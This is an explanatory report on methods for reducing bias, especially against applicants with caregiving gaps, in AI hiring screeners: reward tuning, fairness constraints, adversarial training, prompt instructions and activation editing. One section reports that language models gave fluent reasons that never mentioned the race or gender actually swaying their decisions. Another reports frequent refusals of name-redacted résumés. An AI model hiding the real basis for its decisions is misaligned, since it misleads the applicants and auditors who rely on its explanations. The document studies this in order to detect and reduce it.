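In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to rewrite job advertisements rather than judge applicants. They rewarded the model when its wording led a matching engine to recommend a group of candidates whose mix of genders and locations was closer to a target. In one advertisement, the model changed "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to".

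The reward was a poor guide to how women fared. On advertisements from the website Hacker News, the diversity score improved by 14.1%, but women's adverse impact ratio stayed at 0.84. When the candidates came from a public collection of biographies, the diversity score improved slightly while women's ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.55. On data from a real hiring platform, women's ratio rose from 0.618 to 0.668, a change significant only at the 10% level, while the diversity score got worse. Even two measures of diversity can move in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that training a model to treat the sexes more equally will help carers.

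More recent research uses counterfactual pairs in the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. The study's reward model, which grades answers during training, may be part of the cause. It gave the same answer a higher grade when the prompt described a white or male person.

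Researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it should not, they rewarded the model for answering both prompts equally well. In one version, they rewrote the answer about a man to refer to a woman, then had the grader score both answers under the prompt about the woman, so that the grader's bias would not distort the comparison. The methods reduced differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

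This method could suit a language-model screener that writes assessments of candidates, because it compares the quality of two texts without requiring identical wording. The labels also offer a way to handle cases like the nurse's licence. But the pairs covered only race and gender, and there is little reason to expect the benefit to extend to carers automatically. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, general post-training helped women and Black candidates but hurt disabled ones. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples they examined and race in 5.1%, so mentioning a group in the training data does not seem to be enough to help that group.

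### A test for caregiving gaps

None of these experiments tested caregiving gaps, and no one appears to have published an experiment that trained a hiring model on résumés with and without them. To test whether the method works, researchers would need to know the true size of the penalty and keep some clues out of training.

Researchers can't tell from real callbacks how much of the difference between applicants is a penalty for a caregiving gap. They could instead take real résumés, assign callbacks by qualifications, and then lower the callback chances of everyone with a gap by 10 percentage points, much as Ceccon and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. If a model trained on these callbacks penalized gaps beyond the effect of qualifications, that penalty would come from the one the researchers added.

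The training pairs might cover only stated childcare breaks in teaching and accounting. The test would use other people's résumés, with eldercare breaks, unexplained gaps, and gaps visible only as short experience for the applicant's age. It should also include occupations not in the training pairs, such as nursing and software development. Researchers should train each kind of model several times, as Garg and colleagues did. They should compare pairs that change only the gap line with pairs that also change dates and experience. They should also include a model with the gap deleted from its input and one trained on copies of résumés without gaps.

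Testing only on pairs would be a mistake. In the invented pool, the model trained to ignore the gap line would pass any test that changes only that line, but it would still score people with gaps 4.3 points lower. The researchers also need to compare different people, with and without gaps, who have the same assigned qualifications, and to check, as in an audit, that scores still fall when a required qualification is missing.

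If the penalty fell from 10 points to 1 for stated childcare breaks but stayed at 8 for eldercare, the model would have learnt to ignore certain phrases rather than caregiving gaps in general. Adding eldercare résumé pairs to the training data might fix that case, but the researchers would then need to test the model on other clues it had not seen in training.

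## Constraining the model's outcomes

A constraint controls a model's results for whole groups, while counterfactual training controls how it scores two versions of one résumé. The developer trains the model to make as few errors as possible while keeping different groups' results within a set distance of each other. An "error" usually means disagreeing with a past callback decision, so the constraint has to counteract the penalty in those labels.

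### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, state the problem roughly like this:

minimise P(*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*), subject to |P(*h*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*h*(*X*) = 1)| ≤ ε for every group *a*

Here *X* is the application, *h*(*X*) is the model's decision (1 for a callback), *Y* is the employer's past decision, *A* is the applicant's group and ε is the tolerance. This constraint, known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates.

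The formula compares each group with the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness methods, points out that two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the tolerance. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the callback rates for women (13%) and men (14.6%) are each 0.8 points from the average, so a tolerance of one point would allow the entire 1.6-point difference.

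Equalized odds, or equal error rates, compares only people with the same label. The model must select the same share of each group among applicants whom employers called back, and likewise among those whom employers rejected.

Agarwal and colleagues mention two flaws in requiring equal selection rates that this second constraint avoids. A model can equalize selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Requiring equal rates also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever outcomes differ between groups, though this is a flaw only if the labels are correct.

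### The reductions method step by step

Ordinary training procedures add up errors on individual examples, so they have no direct way to follow a rule about group averages. Agarwal and colleagues' method converts the rule into costs for individual examples:

1. Train an ordinary model, counting each disagreement with a past decision as a cost of 1.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
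3. If a group's rate is too low, make it cheaper for the model to call back members of that group and more expensive to call back everyone else.
4. Retrain with the new costs and compare the rates again, raising the price of whichever constraint the model still breaks.
5. Stop when neither a new model nor new costs would improve the result by more than a chosen amount. Keep all the models, and pick one at random to decide each application.

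The adjustments in the third step add up to zero across the pool. If training subtracts 0.44 from the cost of calling back each of the 120 people with gaps, it adds 0.06 to the cost for each of the other 880.

The random draw in the last step gives a better trade-off between errors and equality, but it can give two identical applicants different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of penalties and keeps a single model, which is practical when there are only a few groups.

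The method works with any training procedure that can penalize errors on some examples more than others. It needs each person's group during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without it.

A developer still has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Nobody in the pool had more than a 15% chance of a callback, so the model that makes the fewest errors rejects everyone, which satisfies both constraints perfectly. To get a useful model, the employer would have to weight a missed callback much more heavily than a wasted interview, or set the number of interviews in advance.

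### Adversarial training and separate cutoffs

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected trait from the hiring model's internal representation of an applicant. Training penalises the hiring model when the adversary predicts the trait correctly, which pushes the hiring model to score applicants without encoding the trait.

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tested this on 24,000 synthetic profiles. Each profile had one score based only on the candidate's competencies and another biased against women. They trained a scorer built on BERT, an early language model, and looked at its top 500 candidates. Gender was not an input, but the candidates' short biographies revealed it.

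| Training | Women in the top 500 | Share of the best candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores with an adversary | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| Biased scores with revealing words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |

For the last row, the researchers identified the words that most influenced the biased model and masked those that seemed to reveal gender. The influential words in women's biographies included "children", "family" and "husband".

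The adversary removed most of the bias. In a plot of the model's internal representations, candidates again grouped by labour sector rather than by gender, but men and women were still distinguishable within each sector. The model trained with the adversary also found more of the best candidates than the one trained on unbiased scores, so part of its gain probably came from something other than removing bias. An employer could train the adversary to predict the caregiving gap instead of gender. It should then check whether a newly trained classifier can still detect the gap.

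A developer can also leave the model alone and adjust its decisions afterwards, for example by giving people with gaps a lower cutoff. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, this left no detectable difference in selection rates or error rates, but it sometimes caused more errors than their own method. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose at random among several cutoffs for each group while changing as few decisions as possible. They approximately met both constraints at once, along with a third requiring that the people selected from each group be equally likely to deserve selection. Accuracy fell by little more than the theoretical minimum.

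Separate cutoffs require the employer to know each new applicant's group. If the groups are based on sex, the employer also has to check whether the law allows separate cutoffs.

### Equal rates for women and men

Most research on constraints concerns sex or race, but equalizing callback rates for women and men may not help carers, even if an employer expects it to. In the pool, employers called back 65 women and 73 men. Raising the callback rate for women without a gap from 15% to 17% adds eight callbacks and brings the overall rate for women to 14.6%, the same as for men, but the rate for applicants with a gap stays at 5%.

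Training a model to stay accurate would lead it to this solution. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the most accurate way to raise a group's selection rate is to accept its rejected members with the highest predicted chances. In the pool, those are women without gaps.

A looser constraint might have no effect, because women's callback rate is already 89% of men's, above the four-fifths ratio that US regulators use as a rough warning sign.

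The outcome may be different if the model isn't given applicants' sex. If the gap is the only feature in the data that differs between women and men, the model can equalise outcomes for the sexes only by treating people with and without gaps alike, which removes the caregiving penalty as a side effect. But real résumés contain many other clues to sex, and a model could use them to select more women without gaps instead.

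### Constraining the gap and sex together

Requiring equal callback rates for people with and without gaps addresses the penalty directly. With 138 callbacks, the 120 people with gaps receive about 17 instead of 6. Women and men also receive callbacks at equal rates, because sex had no separate effect in this pool.

Requiring equal rates also removes legitimate differences. In the variant of the pool where short experience lowers an applicant's chances by 3 points, people with gaps would be 2.4 points behind on average even without a caregiving penalty. A strict constraint removes that difference along with the penalty.

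An employer might want to constrain both sex and gaps, but two separate constraints can leave mothers where they started:

| Group | Employers' callback rate | Equal by sex | Equal by sex and equal by gap | Equal for all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 women without a gap | 15% | 17% | 16% | 13.8% |
| 100 women with a gap | 5% | 5% | 5% | 13.8% |
| 480 men without a gap | 15% | 15% | 12% | 13.8% |
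| 20 men with a gap | 5% | 5% | 58% | 13.8% |

In the fourth column, the callback rate is 13.8% for women, men, people with gaps and people without them. The model achieves this by calling back more than half of the 20 men with gaps. This case is extreme, but a model could move in this direction if employers had penalised mothers' gaps more than fathers'. To prevent this, the developer has to constrain the callback rate for each combination of sex and gap.

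The data requirements grow with each constraint. Enforcing equal rates by sex requires a record of each past applicant's sex, and enforcing equal rates by gap requires a record of their caregiving gaps. The constraint in the last column requires both records for the same people.

A constraint that holds in the training data may also fail on new applicants, especially for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues show that the possible violation typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size. For a callback rate of 13.8%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the 500 women, 6 points for the 120 people with gaps and 15 points for the 20 men with gaps. The last margin is larger than the penalty the employer is trying to remove. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 500 men with gaps, which would require about 25,000 applicants in total.

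### Why equal error rates preserve the penalty

A model that copies every past decision in the pool would call back 5% of people with gaps and 15% of everyone else, as employers did. It would still pass the test, because its error rates are measured against those decisions and are zero in both groups.

Real models are less accurate, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Let *t* be the share of past callbacks that the model selects and *f* the share of past rejections that it selects. If both are equal across groups, the caregiving penalty is:

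(0.15 − 0.05) × (*t* − *f*)

A model that selects 60% of past callbacks (*t*) and 6% of past rejections (*f*) keeps 5.4 points of the original 10-point penalty. The better a model distinguishes past callbacks from past rejections, the more of the penalty it keeps. The penalty disappears only when *t* equals *f*, meaning the model can't distinguish the two groups.

The test fails because it assumes the labels are correct. Employers rejected 12 people with gaps who would have received callbacks if applicants with gaps had been called back at the ordinary rate. If a model selects those 12, the test counts each one as an error. Peña and colleagues could see that their biased model was missing good women only because the profiles in their data included unbiased scores, which an employer's records lack.

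### Labels based on job performance

Equal error rates would make more sense if the labels recorded who does the job well. But screening models usually learn from recruiters' decisions because employers lack performance data (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*).

Performance data would be scarce. They studied 799,000 applications to eight US technology companies, where an average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening and about 2 received offers. If one in 18 callbacks led to an offer in the invented pool, the six callbacks to people with gaps would produce a third of an offer. An employer would need about 3,000 applicants to learn how one person with a gap performed.

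Those few would also be unusual, since they got through despite the penalty. Parasurama and Ipeirotis had a similar problem when they estimated how hiring managers would judge applicants the managers never saw. They gave extra weight to people who had passed the screening despite being unlikely to. An employer could weight performance records in the same way, but only if some people with gaps were hired. Interviewing a random sample of applicants with gaps would make such hires more likely.

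Performance measures are also biased. Output is less open to prejudice than supervisors' ratings, but total output penalises part-time workers, so output per hour would usually be fairer. Ceccon and colleagues consider some measurement bias inevitable, and the practical concern is whether it disadvantages one group more than others.

An employer could also decide in advance what makes a good application and label past applications by that standard. Peña and colleagues' unbiased scores work this way, using weights that human resources experts chose for competencies such as education, previous experience and availability. Those scores favour neither sex because the synthetic men and women are equally qualified. Real carers would lose points on experience, and possibly on availability, since Flemish recruiters already doubted that carers would be available. A label can therefore be neutral between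 women and men in a test dataset and still penalise caregiving.

### Favouring people who resemble the group

Some constrained models use the protected trait in training but not in scoring. They must still produce equal results across groups, which they can do only by using other features that are more common in one group. The method of training with the gap and then setting it to the same value for everyone doesn't have this requirement.

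Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, but hair length had never affected hiring. When the researchers required equal hiring rates for men and women, the model began to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the past employers would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

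They found a milder version in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. With the constraint, the model rejected 43 test applicants it would otherwise have accepted. Five were women, and all five resembled male applicants in their other features. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model would favour fields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. It could therefore reject a woman because she applied to study machine learning, even though the constraint was meant to help women.

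A constraint on caregiving gaps could go wrong in the same way. If people with gaps more often list volunteering at a school, the model can raise their callback rate by rewarding school volunteering. Someone who spent three years caring for a parent and did no volunteering would gain nothing and might lose out to a volunteer with no gap.

When the other features identify the group almost perfectly, withholding the trait changes very little, because the model can still apply separate cutoffs to each group. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the trait openly.

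### Constraints with and without access to the trait

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove that this is a general feature of the best models that can't see the trait. The most accurate score that satisfies equal selection depends on both the predicted outcome and an estimate of which group the person belongs to. In the pool, for example, having fewer years of experience than years since graduation raises the estimated chance of a gap from 12% to 55%.

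They also prove that such a model can rank an applicant above someone in the same group who has a stronger prediction. With yes-or-no decisions, an applicant may even be rejected when the employer interviews many people but accepted when it interviews fewer, which would be hard to justify to the applicant.

An employer that doesn't know applicants' protected trait could guess each applicant's group and apply that group's cutoff. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that this generally fails to equalise results. Their method instead uses the probability that a person belongs to each group. On data about law students' grades and local crime rates, it balanced accuracy and equality almost as well as is possible when the trait is known. It handles only two groups, so it couldn't constrain outcomes for all four combinations of sex and caregiving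 gap.

They also show that a partial constraint can distribute its benefits very differently depending on its design. One version narrows the difference a little for everyone. Another equalises scores completely where doing so loses little accuracy and leaves the other scores unchanged. If an employer asked to halve the caregiving penalty, the second version might help people with short gaps and do nothing for those with long ones.

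Having the trait usually helps. *FairNet* (2025) compared no access, partial access and full access, and its fairness results generally improved with more access.

Some methods don't need data on the protected trait, even in training. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use a statistical procedure to sort people into hidden groups based on their other features, then reduce those groups' influence on predictions. They report much smaller disparities on standard datasets with a modest loss of accuracy. On résumés, though, the procedure might group applicants by seniority instead of by whether they have gaps. For yes-or-no predictions, it can also choose the grouping with the smallest difference in outcomes, which could make it less likely to find the group that employers penalise.

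The result is also hard to check without group data. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how wrong a model's predictions could be for a group when the auditor can only guess who belongs to it. In the pool, guessing gaps from the experience signal misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 applicants. Even if the predictions looked right on average for the guessed group, the formula would guarantee only that the average error for people who really have gaps is at most 83 points. An employer that wants to constrain the model's outcomes for people with caregiving gaps should therefore record which applicants have them.

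### Accuracy costs

On most standard datasets, constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues tested several methods on data about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Almost all the methods greatly reduced the differences between groups while adding few errors. The main exception was a Dutch census dataset, which was used to predict who had a prestigious occupation.

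Lipton and colleagues compared a constrained model that couldn't see the trait with separate cutoffs for each group. The figures below show one group's selection rate as a percentage of the other's, so 100% means equal rates:

| Prediction | No constraint | Trait used only in training | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
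| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The two constrained columns have the same accuracy, which was within one percentage point of the unconstrained model's except for credit card default, where it fell from 82% to 74%. The constrained model relied on an approximation, so better methods might narrow the gap between the columns. They can't reverse it, because Lipton and colleagues prove that a model that doesn't use the trait can never beat the best separate cutoffs at the same selection rates. Separate cutoffs pick the strongest candidates in each group, and any other choice replaces some of them with weaker ones.

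These losses of accuracy all depend on the labels, which record whom past employers called back. Suppose an employer picks 138 people from the pool. If all of them come from the applicants without gaps, about 21 will be people who were called back. If the employer selects applicants with and without gaps at equal rates, the number falls to 19, so measured accuracy drops. But if people with gaps are as good as everyone else, the employer finds 21 good candidates either way.

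Peña and colleagues also found that reducing the bias improved their model when they measured it against unbiased scores. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) therefore measures the loss from equal selection in hiring twice, once against biased signals of candidates' value and once against their true value.

### What happens after the shortlist

Hiring managers can undo much of a constraint's effect. Parasurama and Ipeirotis used their hiring data to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of women and men, for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but only 41% of the candidates who got past the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the shares were 23%, 50% and 36%.

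The simulation assumed that managers were unbiased. Women's share fell because the model had to lower its cutoff to shortlist enough women. Managers tend to value the same qualities the model scores highly, so they rated the additional women lower. The constraint achieved less when managers' ratings matched the model's more closely.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting women and men whom managers are likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this produced more diverse hires than any other constraint they tested. But if managers penalise caregiving gaps, a model that predicts their ratings will favour the carers they penalise least, perhaps those with the shortest breaks. A carer with a longer break may still not reach an interview.

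## Instructing or editing a language model to disregard a trait

An employer can try to change how a language-model screener treats applicants without retraining the model. The employer can instruct the model in the prompt to disregard a trait. If the employer runs the model on its own computers, it can also alter the model's internal calculations while the model processes a résumé.

### Instructions that failed in realistic prompts

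Instructions are easy to add, work with any model, and did well in early tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether they still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks had models screen 111 real IT résumés, changing names and pronouns to signal race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness.

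With a bare prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the difference between Black and White applicants' interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. The difference was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest difference in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points.

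The differences always favoured Black applicants and women, and were generally smaller for sex than for race. Meta's description includes language about diversity, but deleting it barely changed the results. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the race difference in the Meta test. The difference returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Employers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one prompt will work in another.

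*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 experiment in Japanese, found a similar result. Five models scored 60 résumés, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to completely disregard the applicant's name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

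Deleting the name removed nearly the whole difference. This was almost guaranteed, because the prompts differed only in the name. A caregiving gap leaves other traces on a résumé, so deleting it is less effective. Deleting names also caused a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two other prompts on older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One asked for reasons, and the other told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reliably reduced the differences between men and women. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* warns that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

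None of these experiments told a model to disregard caregiving gaps. One of Karvonen and Marks's instructions mentioned pregnancy, but they didn't test how the models treated pregnant applicants. An instruction about gaps could plausibly work better than one about names. A recruiter might openly weigh a gap, so the model may be able to ignore it when told to.

"Ignore employment gaps" is also ambiguous. If an applicant was out of work for two of twelve years, the model could count either ten years of experience or twelve. A clearer instruction would be to count relevant experience up to five years and give no weight to when the applicant worked. The employer would still have to test that instruction in its actual prompt.

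### Why the written reasoning did not reveal the bias

Employers may not be able to catch bias by reading the reasoning that many models can write out before giving a decision. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model cited race or gender, even where interview rates clearly differed. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases either.

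In one example, the model read the same résumé, from someone with a military IT background, under two names. It accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that the core skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the difficulty of a task affects how much a model's written reasoning shows about what determined its answer. A model may need written steps to solve a hard mathematics problem, so the steps have to contain much of what determines the answer. It can judge a résumé without them, and most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision. The explanation can then be fluent and relevant but omit what determined the decision.

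*Biases in the Blind Spot* found the same problem in 2026, using the same collection of résumés. It looked for features that changed a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Gender and race were each such a feature in five of the seven models, with effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Training a model to reason didn't seem to help. On loan applications, a reasoning model and a comparable ordinary model left the same number of biases unmentioned.

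Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics much more openly than the other models, but its decisions could still depend on them. In university admissions, for example, it counted an applicant's background as a positive that "adds diversity value".

A caregiving penalty could be even harder to recognise in written reasoning. A model can cite "limited recent experience", which may be a legitimate concern or a reaction to the gap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* acknowledges that its method doesn't catch a model that cites a proxy instead of the trait. But the method accepts features that people propose, so an auditor could use it to test caregiving gaps. Comparing decisions on paired résumés would reveal the penalty whatever reasons the model gave.

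### How a trait becomes a direction

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer recalculates. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If résumés with women's names tend to fall further along some line through that space than the same résumés with men's names, that line is a gender direction. Later layers can use an applicant's position along it, much as a regression uses a feature.

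In a language model, the closest equivalent to a fitted model's weight on caregiving gaps is a direction in activation space, which researchers can look for by comparing activations on different inputs.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to find such directions. They train a linear classifier to predict the trait from the activations, remove the direction it used, and repeat with what remains until no linear classifier can do better than always guessing the most common group. After 35 rounds on word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85.0%.

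*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the difference between the two groups' averages protected about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed other information less.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single step can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a trait exactly when every group has the same average activations:

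average of *x* among people with the trait = average of *x* among people without it

Here *x* is the list of activations. The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

Groups with equal averages can still be told apart. If everyone without a gap scores 0 on some scale, while half of those with a gap score −1 and half score +1, both groups average 0. A linear classifier can't separate them, but the rule "anything other than 0 means a gap" separates them perfectly. Language models can apply nonlinear rules like this one. Researchers are working on erasing nonlinear information too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, trains new classifiers on the erased activations to measure how much can still be recovered about the trait and how much useful information remains.

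The guarantee also applies only to the dataset used to fit the eraser, taken as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be undetectable across all professions in a dataset but still detectable among nurses, so they trained some of their classifiers within one profession at a time.

Bias can also return if someone retrains the part of the model that makes the decision. *LEACE* erased gender from representations of short biographies, which a classifier then used to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. An employer that edits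 a model and then fine-tunes it on past callbacks could bring back a caregiving penalty in the same way.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a related method, affine concept editing, on four open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and change. For each trait, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and texts that signal the other, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
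2. Subtract one average from the other. Scale the result by how much each activation normally varies, then shorten it to length 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to *b* along that direction.

The last step is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *v* · *u* is its position along the direction, and *v*′ is the edited list. If women's résumés average 3 along the gender direction and men's average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves a résumé at 3.4 and one at 0.7 both to 2, and changes nothing at right angles to that direction.

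The edit applies to every piece of text at every layer. Otherwise, a later layer could recover the applicant's sex from the name, which is still on the résumé. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

They calculated the directions from short, artificial descriptions of decisions such as hiring and lending, then tested the edit on the real résumés. In the realistic prompts, differences in interview rates fell below 1 percentage point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 in all of them.

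The edit also worked when only a college signalled race. The researchers removed other identifying details and listed applicants as members of an alumni technology group, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The unedited models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference. A college can also signal prestige or location, but a direction calculated from explicit signals of race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on either.

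The side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
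| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to bias correction, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. If the difference between two groups is 12 points, raising the less favoured group to the other's level increases the overall rate by only 6. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to recheck its cutoff.

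Other attempts have been less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias in two smaller models by erasing race from them, but the edit worked less well on prompts with a different format. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Employers that can use a model only through its provider's interface can't make such edits.

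### Why removing gender leaves the caregiving penalty

These edits targeted race and gender. If a screener penalizes mothers and fathers equally for a gap, as ChatGPT did in Frermann and colleagues' test, the penalty doesn't depend on the applicant's sex, so removing gender leaves it in place.

Removing gender could even make mothers worse off. Suppose a model in the invented pool of 1,000 applicants adds 1.6 percentage points to every woman's chance of a callback, which exactly offsets the difference that gaps cause between the sexes. Women with gaps then have a 6.6% chance. An edit that splits the advantage evenly takes 0.8 points from women and gives 0.8 to men. Women with gaps drop to 5.8%, women as a group fall 1.6 points behind men again, and a gap still lowers any applicant's chance by 10 points. The concern is realistic because the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women.

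If a model penalises only mothers, removing gender could help them. But the model might then spread the penalty across mothers and fathers instead of dropping it.

### What an edit for caregiving would need

A developer can't find a caregiving direction just by comparing real applicants with and without gaps. In the pool, people with gaps are more often women and far more often have short experience for their age. The difference between the two groups' averages would mix caregiving with sex and experience, and the edit would remove some of all three.

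Matched résumés are a better starting point. Each pair should have the same qualifications and years of experience, with men's and women's names equally common among the résumés with and without gaps. The set should cover childcare and eldercare across different occupations and wordings, including gaps that appear only in the dates. A few extra pairs should also match on age, since an applicant with a gap is usually older than one with the same experience and no gap.

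The comparison also determines what the edit removes. Comparing childcare gaps with layoffs of the same length isolates the reason for the gap, so an edit along that direction might lead the model to treat carers like people who had been laid off. But in Weisshaar's study, laid-off applicants still received almost 40% fewer callbacks than employed ones. To remove the penalty for time out of work as well, the developer needs to compare gaps with continuous employment.

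The developer should then check that the direction affects decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for credit decisions that adds a demographic direction to the model's activations at increasing strengths and counts how many decisions flip. If adding a caregiving direction to the activations for résumés without gaps doesn't change their scores, removing it is unlikely to help applicants with gaps.

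### How the edit could remove experience too

Even with perfectly matched résumés, a model may represent gaps and experience along overlapping directions because the two are correlated in its training text. If the cosine between the directions is 0.6, removing the gap direction also removes 36% (0.6²) of the difference that a later layer would read between experienced and inexperienced applicants.

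*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method for limiting this kind of damage. It equalises the groups' averages but keeps the activations' correlation with something the developer wants to preserve. The researchers tested it on how language models choose between "he" and "she" after a job title. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as expecting plumbers to be men, but keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 3 8B, both LEACE and the new method removed most of the stereotype's influence. The factual signal originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0, which fell to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with the new method.

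An employer could in principle choose to preserve information about experience. However, the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and the edit for race and gender covered every layer.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a trait is associated with the quality a model is supposed to judge, linear erasure of the trait across the whole population must either destroy the linear information about that quality or leave the trait detectable among people who are equal in that quality.

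In the variant of the pool where short experience lowers the score by 3 points, people with gaps average 2.4 points lower than people without them, even with no caregiving penalty. Erasure has to make the two averages equal, which it can do by ignoring experience or by scoring people with gaps 2.4 points above equally experienced people without them. It could also count experience differently in the two groups, but then the gap would still affect the score.

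He and colleagues propose erasing the trait separately among people who are equal on the relevant quality. They tested this on chest X-rays, trying to hide whether the patient had a chest tube while preserving the information needed to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Ordinary erasure lowered a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while their method lowered it only to 0.865. But among images with the same diagnosis, a stronger classifier could still detect the tube with an AUC of about 0.77 after either method.

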